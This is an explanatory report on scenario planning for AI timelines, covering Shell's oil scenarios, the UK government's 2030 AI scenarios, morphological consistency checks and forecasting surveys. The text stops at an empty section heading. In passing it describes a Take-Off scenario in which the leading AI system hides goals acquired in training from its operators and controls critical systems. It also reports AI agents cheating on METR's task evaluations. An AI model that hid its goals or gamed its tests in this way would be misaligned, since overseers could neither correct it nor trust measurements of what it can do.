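# Scenario planning for AI timelines in government and long-horizon investment

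## What scenario planning is and what it asks about AI

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how the world might develop and work out how a decision they have to make now would turn out in each. American defence analysts developed the method in the 1950s, the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and governments and some large investment funds now apply it to artificial intelligence.

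They do so because their commitments last longer than opinions about AI. A fund that promises a pension to a 25-year-old in 2026 may still be paying it around 2090. Power lines and substations stay in service for forty years or more, and a training system shapes people's skills for their whole working lives. Opinion about AI can reverse within a budget year. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) follows published estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) will arrive. Only one of the forecasters it follows moved the date closer during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did.

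Forecasts of specific achievements have also missed by years. In 2022, AI experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts. This doesn't mean that AI's effects on wages or tax receipts will also come early, because those effects, unlike a medal, depend on people buying and using AI.

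### The terms, on one example

In an invented example, a labour ministry in 2026 plans a course in payroll and accounts work for 10,000 people aged 33, who will retire in 2060. The course costs $20,000 per person, or $200 million in total, and raises each graduate's pay by $2,500 a year from 2029.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how probable it is. "There is a 40% chance that software will do most payroll work by 2035" is a forecast that somebody can check in 2035. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test a decision, with or without a probability. For example, the ministry might use a scenario in which AI systems can handle a company's payroll by 2029, employers keep their experienced staff for a while to take responsibility for mistakes, and the pay advantage from the course disappears at the end of 2031. The scenario doesn't have to be likely,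 but it has to be consistent and challenging enough to test the plan.

A stress test estimates how a policy, budget or portfolio would fare under a stated adverse scenario. In this one, the graduates earn higher pay for three years, worth $75 million in total, and the course costs $200 million. If the advantage lasted until they retired, they would collect $800 million over 32 years. Ignoring interest, the course breaks even if the advantage lasts eight years, to the end of 2036. The ministry can therefore judge whether the course pays for itself by forecasting payroll work up to 2036, without forecasting AI in 2060. The trainees are in a harder position because they will be 43 in 2036, with 24 working years left.

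Some of the ministry's uncertainty is ordinary risk, for which past data give usable probabilities. It can estimate how many people will drop out from earlier courses, and how many will die before 67 from mortality tables. The demand for payroll clerks in 2045 is a matter of deep uncertainty, which means the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the list of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes, which applies here because a finance ministry may want its money back while a union wants its members in work.

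Asking more experts does not solve the problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put many forecasting questions to AI experts. About half of the variation in the answers came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, which seems too strong for AI, since the ministry will know a great deal about payroll software by 2031. But it has to commit the money in 2026. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, therefore ask which actions today will serve long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

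### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Scenarios began with the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes a 1957 RAND survey in which Kahn and Irwin Mann told analysts to distinguish "statistical" uncertainty from "real" uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation and can be handled by calculation, while real uncertainty comes from differing assumptions and objectives, which faster computers can't resolve. Kahn wrote scenarios to think about the real kind. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), he defined a scenario as a description of a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, and he insisted that it was not a predictive device. He also conceded that scenarios may be little or no help with the possibilities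 they leave out, a weakness that any set of AI scenarios shares.

The method changed when businesses adopted it. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts how planners from General Electric and Shell approached Kahn, and how both then replaced the sequence of events with alternative end states, regardless of how those were reached. General Electric's team attached rough probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market. Shell's team refused, because numbers would make the scenarios look like forecasts. Scenarios for AI should include the sequence again, because a fund that pays pensions every month can get into serious trouble in a slump in 2031 even if the world of 2045 is very rich.

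Pierre Wack directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. His own account, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), is the best known, and it begins with a failed exercise at Shell's French company. His team built four scenarios by combining two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the French oil market, but these gave managers nothing they could act on. It helped instead to identify what past events had already determined about the future. The planners examined the oil exporters one by one and found that none had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the revenue from rapid production. Those with the most oil had good reason to leave it in the ground. A sharp rise in prices was therefore close to certain, though its timing and size remained uncertain.

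In 1972 the planners presented this to Shell's top management alongside a rival scenario in which oil stayed plentiful, and they listed what the rival required. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil region at once, exporters would have to deplete their only asset to suit consumers, and there could be no war or accident, because no spare capacity would remain. They called it the "three-miracles" scenario. Listing what a scenario requires is useful, and it works just as well for a budget based on the unstated assumption that AI will change nothing.

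Shell's planners still got the date wrong. They expected the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. The editors of the Harvard Business Review, introducing Wack's article, claimed only that management was prepared for the crisis, "if not the timing". Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after they saw them. In 1973 his team added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the shock by 5 and by 15 years, roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay one off. The team used these to measure regret, which is the gap, in a given scenario, between the results of the chosen option and the best one. A pension fund preparing for AI faces much the same question of what it would lose if the change came 15 years late.

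Historians who have worked in the archives are more sceptical. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) treats part of the story as myth-making by Wack and his successors. It argues that the scenarios were also tools of influence, since Shell took the early ones to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios were directly linked to Shell's strategy or profits, and credits much of the method's reputation to a business press with an interest in selling it. Wack was writing about his own department more than a decade after the event, so his article is better evidence of how to build a scenario that managers will take seriously than of any money the scenarios made. Its most reliable figure is probably the two thirds who did nothing, since he had no reason to invent it.

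The method spread anyway. Former Shell employees and their associates founded a consultancy, the Global Business Network, in 1988, and scenarios passed between multinationals, national planning commissions and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The UK government wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced them in June 2026. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has included an AI scenario in a stress test of its portfolio.

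### Three dates in one timeline

An AI timeline is a view, often a probability distribution, of when AI reaches a stated capability or economic effect. People who quote one often leave out which of the two they mean. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. For budgets and portfolios the last of these needs to be something an accountant could find, so the dates to keep apart are these:

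- the capability date, when an AI system that can do the work exists;
- the adoption date, when organisations use it widely and let it act with little supervision;
- the economic date, when the effect shows in output, profits or tax receipts.

In the payroll scenario, the capability date is 2029, but the course doesn't lose its value until the end of 2031, when employers have changed whom they hire and what they pay. If employers had taken until 2037 to make those changes, the same capability date would not have harmed the ministry.

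Recent figures show that the dates are only loosely connected. The length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time, a measure of capability in one field, rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to measurements by the evaluation organisation METR cited by the Government Office for Science. ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, which shows a kind of adoption but not how much users let the system do alone. The dates can also arrive out of order. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and a data centre counts towards output while it is being built, whether or not customers ever use its full capacity. Share prices can move before any of the three dates, because investors trade on the profits they expect.

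Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They read the later date as including the time that economic deployment takes, but this is doubtful because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The 69-year gap probably comes more from the wording, since one question asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations. Planners therefore can't rely on the gap to estimate how long adoption takes.

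A more recent and more exact question comes from the panel that Murphy and colleagues run. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Our trainees' retirement year falls inside that range, but the course can fail long before AGI, because a system that is good at payroll would be enough.

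### Governments and funds as users

Governments and long-horizon investors, such as pension and sovereign wealth funds whose obligations or purpose run for decades, both make long commitments with other people's money and have to account for them. Ministers answer to parliament and voters, and boards of trustees answer to their fund's members. Either may have to defend a 2026 decision in 2040, and a written set of scenarios at least records what they considered at the time.

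Governments and funds differ most in what they can do about AI itself. A government can change the outcome, and OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists rules on liability for harm, bans on some uses and preparing the workforce among its options. A scenario that already contains the government's response cannot test that response, so the UK scenarios leave out all intervention by the UK government. A fund mostly takes the course of AI as given. It can vote its shares and press company boards, but it does not write liability law or set taxes.

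Their aims also differ. A government pays for displaced workers' unemployment benefits and retraining, and loses the income tax they paid. A fund has a return target, liabilities to meet, or both. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may still act differently.

This report uses four financial terms when discussing funds. Strategic asset allocation is a fund's long-term division of its money among shares, bonds, property and other assets. The funding ratio is a pension fund's assets divided by the present value of the pensions it owes. A hypothetical fund with $90 billion in assets that owes pensions with a present value of $100 billion has a funding ratio of 90%. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The lower it is, the more a fund must hold today to pay a given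 inflation-linked pension later. The equity risk premium is the extra return investors require for holding shares rather than safe bonds.

The same AI future can affect governments and long-horizon investors in opposite ways. In one of the UK scenarios, AI displaces workers on a large scale while the profits go largely overseas. The British treasury would lose income tax and pay out more in benefits, but a British pension fund that held shares in the foreign companies making those profits would receive some of them.

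## Building a set of AI scenarios

The UK scenario in which work disappears at home while profits go abroad is one of five. To build them, officials listed what they could not know about AI in 2030, combined the possible answers, and discarded the combinations that made no sense. Other governments and investors have built different sets of scenarios for the same future, and a set that suits one decision can be useless for another.

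### How the UK set took shape

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes how the office built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. The team consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government and listed 27 uncertainties, from the structure of the AI market to the world's reliance on global supply chains. It then grouped them under five headings: what AI can do, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. These are the critical uncertainties, factors that are both important to the decision and highly uncertain. Developments that the experts thought nearly certain, such as further improvement in the leading models, went into the background of every scenario, much as Wack's planners at Shell set aside what past events had determined.

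Next, the team gave each uncertainty two plausible but extreme outcomes. Access to AI, for example, could stay with large technology companies or spread to start-ups and open-source developers. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. GO-Science admits that the two-way split is unrealistic, and used it only to reduce the number of combinations before adding the detail back. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full story for each.

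A sceptical minister has reason to question the vote, which eliminated eight coherent futures. Scenarios chosen for being "diverse and interesting" are not necessarily relevant to a pension system or a tax forecast. The team also worked quickly to have material ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and concedes that it may have missed some evidence.

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption, because AI can be widely used without replacing people. This made six uncertainties, each of which officials score from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale mark the plausible range for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations of scores. The new set has many of the same themes as the old one, plus one scenario with new themes, so officials seem to have relied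 more on the earlier sifting and expert judgement than on eliminating combinations afresh.

### A consistency table worked by hand

The elimination step comes from general morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. The analyst lists the factors and the values each can take, compares the values two at a time, and discards every combination that contains an inconsistent pair. This saves a great deal of work when the factors have many values. Six factors at five levels produce 15,625 possible futures, which are too many to judge one by one, but only 375 pairs of values to compare (15 pairs of factors, with 25 pairs of values each).

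In an invented example, a finance ministry chooses four factors with two values each, which gives 16 possible futures and 24 pairs of values from different factors. For each pair, the ministry writes "yes" if the two values can occur together and "no" if they can't. "Displacement" means AI taking over people's jobs, and "security" means that AI does what its operators intend and resists misuse.

| | Capability slow | Capability fast | Adoption limited | Adoption extensive | Displacement low | Displacement high |
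|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adoption limited** | yes | yes | | | | |
| **Adoption extensive** | yes | yes | | | | |
| **Displacement low** | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| **Displacement high** | no | yes | no | yes | | |
| **Security weak** | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes |
| **Security strong** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Slow capability and high displacement don't fit together, because AI that can't finish long tasks is unlikely to replace many workers. Ruling out this pair removes four of the 16 futures. Limited adoption and high displacement don't fit together either, because employers who hardly use AI can't replace many people with it. This pair also appears in four futures, but two of them have already been removed, so ten remain.

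To resolve the question mark, an official has to decide whether organisations would give wide autonomy to AI systems that they can't trust. Writing "no" deletes three more futures and leaves seven. One of the three combines fast capability, extensive adoption, high displacement and weak security, which is the pattern of Take-Off, the most dangerous of the UK scenarios. The Government Office for Science expects most people to trust insecure AI less, but adds that many may use it regardless, and in Take-Off an arms race pushes them to. Officials should therefore write "no" only when nobody can write a believable story containing both values. If they also use it for pairs that are merely unusual, they will delete the futures that are most useful in a stress test.

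*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives three reasons to mark a pair of values "no". The two values may contradict each other by definition, experience may make the pair highly implausible, or the analyst may exclude it on normative grounds, which requires care and a clear label. Both of the ministry's entries rest on experience, so new evidence could overturn them. The paper adds that the check can shrink a typical field by 90% or even 99%. GO-Science's first exercise removed only 59% of the combinations, probably because the values of broad, two-value factors seldom conflict.

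Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that the comparison also tests whether the factors have clear meanings. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, for example, cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which gave 2⁹ = 512 futures. One of its rules for reducing that number deleted every future in which a single developer leads all competitors by at least a year, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and no international agreement exists. The first two statements contradict each other if the leader is American. They don't if the leader is Chinese, because an American developer that has fallen behind is also "less than a year ahead". The rule therefore removed futures with a clear Chinese lead and no international agreement, apparently by accident.

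The centre also excluded, on normative grounds, futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It explains that misuse matters more to policymakers, and acknowledges that the harmless case is not unlikely. An investor in companies that build on such models would want to include that case.

### Five futures on three capability paths

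The finished 2026 set from the Government Office for Science has the scores below. A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete to build the best systems, and that people can easily access them.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
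| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability path, on which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It still writes nearly all code and handles well-defined jobs as well as a competent assistant, though a person occasionally has to step in. In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialised data slow progress after 2028, and AI spreads through firms at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century. A fall in the prices of AI assets in 2028 holds back British growth without causing a recession. Accountancy is among the hardest-hit fields even in Slow Burn, so the payroll course from the earlier invented example isn't safe in any of the UK scenarios.

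In Open Frontier, AI reaches the same capability for a different reason, a geopolitical conflict that interrupts the supply of chips. Businesses run short of computing power, so they turn to cheap open-weight models and often give them considerable autonomy. The economy gains more than in Slow Burn, but firms in finance, technology and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals and hostile states use the same models, and attacks generally outpace defences.

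On the middle path, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, the favorable version of this path, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. Unemployment stays stable and real wages rise. The office thinks the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

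In Transformation Economy, AI with the same abilities raises unemployment to recession levels. Only half of the people it replaces find new jobs. Lower consumer spending cancels nearly all the growth expected from AI, and much of the profit goes overseas, with two American companies developing the leading systems.

Both scenarios score 3 for capability, so a finance ministry can't tell from AI's abilities in 2030 whether its budget will gain or lose. It also can't tell from this pair what causes the gain or loss, because the other five scores all differ. To find out how much concentrated ownership matters, the ministry would have to write a variant of Transformation Economy that raises distribution to 3 and changes nothing else.

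Take-Off is the only scenario on the highest capability path. AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls these systems, gives close allies limited access some months later, and releases them to the public after that. Growth returns to the rates of the post-war boom, driven by investment and the spending of the rich, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system has acquired goals in training that it keeps hidden from its operators, and it has significant control over critical systems.

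### Why the British government does nothing in its own scenarios

GO-Science leaves British policy responses out of its scenarios, a practice it calls "policy off". Including them can distort the measured effect of a new policy, as an invented retraining scheme shows. Suppose AI displaces 100,000 people in a scenario and half of them find new jobs without help. If the scheme would raise that share to 60%, an analyst would credit it with 10,000 jobs. But if the scenario already included a retraining programme and put re-employment at 60%, an analyst who added the scheme would either count those 10,000 people twice or conclude that the scheme achieved nothing.

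The rule assumes that the government will do nothing before 2030, which GO-Science itself finds implausible. Most of its experts thought that a good outcome would need policy, so the rule left the first edition with five unfavourable scenarios. The 2026 edition added Augmented Growth for balance, but that scenario fits the rule poorly. In it, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed shared safety standards, and AI has transformed public services. It is hard to see how either could happen without a decision by the UK government.

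A pension fund can't use a policy-off scenario as it stands, because a jump in unemployment to recession levels would almost certainly bring emergency benefits, tax changes or limits on AI. Trustees who use the Transformation Economy scenario need to add a government response, perhaps in two versions, since a heavy tax on AI profits and a large rise in public borrowing would hurt different assets.

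### What other sets vary and leave out

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios that differ almost entirely in whether progress in AI capability stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

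For each scenario they also estimate the longest coding task that AI will complete more than half the time by mid-2030, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If progress stalls, the length doubles once and stays at 4 hours, which METR's measurements had already exceeded by the month of publication. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before and the length reaches 2 days. At the current rate it reaches 24 days, and if each doubling comes 10% faster it reaches more than a month.

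This design leaves adoption, jobs and politics open, and Hobbs and colleagues say that rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption. It suits decisions about what to teach or which public services to redesign, but it produces no tax or profit figures. In the "continues" scenario, for example, AI reaches 4 for problem solving but only 3 for physical manipulation. A training ministry can learn more about electricians' prospects from those two scores than from any UK score. The design also has eight variants, a useful feature that the UK set lacks. In "Digital-Only AI", robots and vision lag behind while the other abilities keep their scores, so a planner can see the effect of that one difference.

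The Centre for Future Generations chose almost the opposite emphasis. Its nine factors cover what AI agents can do, safety techniques, the gaps between developers, and rivalry between the United States and China. It treats widespread use and job losses as consequences of these factors rather than as separate ones. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) develops the factors into five year-by-year scenarios: a plateau, the dominance of a few companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off.

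Each story has alternative endings. In the plateau story, the leading company bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, AI shares plunge, but cheap, useful AI spreads anyway. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a research group breaks its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small firms. These alternatives are useful to officials deciding when to regulate or negotiate, because they show which event would call for a decision. But the stories already include government actions, such as a ban on publishing large models, so an official who wanted to test that ban would first have to remove it from the story. An investment fund would have to add nearly all the economics itself.

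*Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026 by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, assumes that AI is widespread in all four of its scenarios. Each scenario covers a different part of life: constant surveillance, companionship, unreliable automated decisions, and work. The report illustrates them with invented objects, including a letter dated January 2035 in which a car insurer refunds a customer $8,634.74 after faulty AI inflated his premiums. All four scenarios could come true together, whereas the UK scenarios are alternatives to one another. The Canadian set is far more useful to a lawyer looking for gaps in privacy or liability law than to an official estimating a budget. Unlike the UK set, its work scenario has adoption going backwards in places, as firms abandon AI systems that don't work, rehire people, and later try again.

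Investors often prefer a grid with two axes. Capital Group, an asset manager, crosses the degree of AI adoption with the stance of policy and financial conditions to get four scenarios. These axes suit a portfolio because adoption affects companies' profits and financial conditions affect what investors will pay for them. The grid also covers a case that investors need to consider, in which AI spreads widely but tight financial conditions bring share prices down anyway. The UK scenarios miss this case because AI asset prices fall in them only where AI progress slows.

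The drawback is that, with only two axes, the grid has no separate axis for capability, job losses, security or the countries where the profits arise. Shell's French team also combined two obvious uncertainties and gave its managers nothing to act on. The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis because it wanted more than two dimensions, but Özcan and colleagues still plot their five scenarios on two axes, speed of progress and concentration of development, as a rough guide for readers. A grid is probably best used to display scenarios developed by another method.

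People who build scenario grids are also tempted to favour one scenario. Startmag's *The future of AI in four scenarios*, another two-axis set for investors, concludes that the evidence leans towards the "constructive" path, in which adoption spreads and productivity rises. A fund that plans only for the favoured scenario is relying on a single forecast. The UK, OECD and Centre for Future Generations sets avoid favouring a scenario by attaching no probabilities.

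### Choices that change the answer

Most of these sets have four or five scenarios, for practical reasons more than scientific ones. A department comparing four versions of a policy must work out 20 outcomes with five scenarios, and 52 with all 13 that passed GO-Science's check. The Centre for Future Generations stopped at about ten storylines to avoid overwhelming its readers. However, a short list leaves out coherent futures, and few users notice. The OECD compromise of four main scenarios and eight variants seems better than either extreme, because a planner can ignore the variants until a decision depends on one of them.

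The choice of horizon is harder to get right. Evidence about the chips, electricity and data available for AI runs to 2030, and there is much less about anything later. The Government Office for Science therefore ends its full narratives in 2030 and adds only a brief outlook to 2040. But an early end date distorts the economics. In Transformation Economy, AI becomes able to do most remote work from 2029 and has displaced a large share of cognitive workers by 2030. The invented payroll scenario allowed more than two years for change in a single occupation. The Government Office for Science may believe change could be that fast, but a scenario that ends in 2030 also can't show how a 2029 breakthrough affects jobs unless the effects arrive that quickly.

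Ending scenarios too early also makes delayed change look as if it will never happen. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect slow progress to 2030 but still expect AI to match people in later decades. The Government Office for Science likewise warns that AI may not keep complementing workers in Augmented Growth, and that large-scale structural unemployment could follow. A long-horizon investor can account for later change by joining scenarios end to end, for example Slow Burn until 2030 and Transformation Economy from 2036. The investor can then test whether the fund would survive both the fall in AI asset prices and the upheaval that follows.

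Whether capability and adoption move together matters most for financial outcomes. The UK paper generally assumes that better AI brings wider use, since reliability creates trust and new applications. That is reasonable as a tendency and keeps the set small, but it means that no UK scenario combines a capability score of 3 or more with an adoption score below 4. The paper acknowledges this gap, noting that law, culture, slow-moving organisations or restricted access could keep very capable AI out of use, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs.

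That omission is serious for a budget or a portfolio. If AI can do most office work but few employers let it, technology companies will have paid for data centres that lack customers, while income tax receipts hold up and employed graduates keep their pay advantage. Shareholders lose money and the treasury is mostly fine, which is roughly the reverse of Transformation Economy. A planner who starts from the UK set should probably add this scenario first.

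Extreme scenarios are more useful to governments than to funds. Hobbs and colleagues include a variant with superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks, and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of their scenarios. Some of their experts thought superintelligence was plausible by 2030. A government has good reason to include such a future, along with the hidden goals of the system in Take-Off, because it can fund safety research, protect infrastructure or restrict dangerous development. For a fund, if civilisation collapses, no portfolio does better than another, so the regret from every choice is zero and the scenario can't help trustees choose. But the high growth, high unemployment and narrow ownership in Take-Off would reward some portfolios and ruin others, and a fund can test the effects of those conditions without including the rogue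 AI.

Disappointing progress is also an extreme, and the UK set barely covers it. Even in its mildest scenario, AI writes nearly all code and improves well beyond its 2026 level. Two of the other sets include a scenario in which progress stalls. In the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario, progress stops in 2028 if an enormous training run gives disappointing results. In the OECD's, it stops soon after 2025, at a level of coding ability that AI has already passed. A fund with much of its money in a few technology companies could write an updated stall scenario that assumes AI gets no better than it is now.

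## Attaching dates and probabilities to the scenarios

A fund that adds a stall scenario still has to decide how much money to stake on it. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work, and argues that calculating probabilities resolves nothing under deep uncertainty. Forecasters reply that anyone who ranks options is already weighting the scenarios, and that nobody can check those weights unless they are stated.

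### Two arguments about probabilities

The UK position is strongest when the scenarios are complete stories. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, points out that vague claims are more likely to come true than detailed ones. The chance that any of the five UK scenarios happens exactly as written is practically zero. The Government Office for Science also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so five percentages would have no reason to add up to 100. A minister who read that Take-Off had an 8% chance wouldn't know which outcomes that figure covered.

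Planners can still assign probabilities to single events, such as unemployment exceeding a stated rate in 2030. The office itself makes such judgements, writing that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that it expects a few firms to keep dominating the market for leading models. But one official may read "likely" as 55% and another as 90%, and nobody will be able to show in 2030 that either was wrong.

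The invented payroll course is a good test of the forecasters' argument. It costs $200 million, and the graduates gain $800 million if their pay advantage lasts until they retire, or $75 million if it disappears at the end of 2031. If those are the only two possibilities, the course has a net gain of $600 million or a net loss of $125 million, and it breaks even on average when the chance of the early end is 600/725, or about 83%. A ministry that goes ahead is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if nobody has written down a number. Writing down an estimate also makes agreement easier, because officials who disagree over whether the chance is 30% or 60% can still agree that it is below 83%.

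The ministry could rank its options without probabilities, so the forecasters go too far if they mean that every ranking needs weights. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss means cancelling the course, while choosing the one with the smallest worst-case regret means running it, because the most the ministry could regret is $125 million if it runs the course and $600 million if it cancels. Both rules depend on the most extreme scenarios in the set, so whoever picks the scenarios has a large hidden influence on the result.

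Sarma and colleagues take a middle position, in which planners use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as exact figures to optimise around. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is. This is good advice when preparation is cheap, but less helpful to a pension fund that has to decide how much return to give up for protection. The most workable compromise is probably to assign no probabilities to the scenarios themselves, put probability ranges on a few dated events that anyone can check, and work out how far those probabilities would have to move to change the decision.

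### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The best-known survey is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. Sarma and colleagues note that a change of wording can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, which is as large as the shift between the two surveys.

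The Forecasting Research Institute found in spring 2026 that superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier than its expert panel does. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median is 2047 and the panel's is 2050. Both groups were predicting when the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, which may be later than AGI itself because people may be slow to concede that a system qualifies. The institute had already corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP* over this distinction, after readers objected that it presented predictions of the panel's answers as plain probabilities.

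On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, participants submit predictions, and the platform combines them and scores people on the results. Metaculus's main AGI question requires a system to pass a Turing test in which the questioner tries to expose it as a machine, and to have the robotic skill to do something like assemble a car from instructions. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the expected date moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year, ending in 2023. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question shows April 2033 as of late February 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters. The expected date was therefore 18 months later than in 2023, despite very fast progress in software in between. The robotics requirement is a likely reason, and it makes the date a poor guide for a planner mainly worried about office work.

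### Extrapolating task length and computing power

A trend model uses a measured series in place of opinion, but someone still has to judge which level of the series matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the most widely used series is built. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long each one takes. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

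METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole series and about 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

To get a date from this trend, a planner has to choose a threshold. One possible threshold is a software project that would take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from the February 2026 figure of 12 hours requires 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 129 days, AI reaches the threshold in June 2027, and if each takes 196 days, in early 2028. For a threshold of a working year, or 2,000 hours, the dates are late 2028 and early 2030. The planner can't determine from the data which threshold matters for wages or profits.

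The series has also become less reliable just as it has become more important. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure above 16 hours, and Metavert found that every newer leading model was missing from the data in October. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected for cheating at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

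Horizons vary by type of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to read and operate a screen. If that ratio still held, a 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of work in an accounting program. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and a new hire could do them without knowing the firm, so the labour ministry would learn more from a test on real payroll files.

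In models based on computing power, the modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with the chosen capability and projects how much developers will be able to afford. The estimate allows for better algorithms, which reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the year in which developers can first afford the required amount. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the 2030s for such models. Spending on chips is fairly easy to track, but the amount of computation required is a guess, and the date depends heavily on it.

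### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

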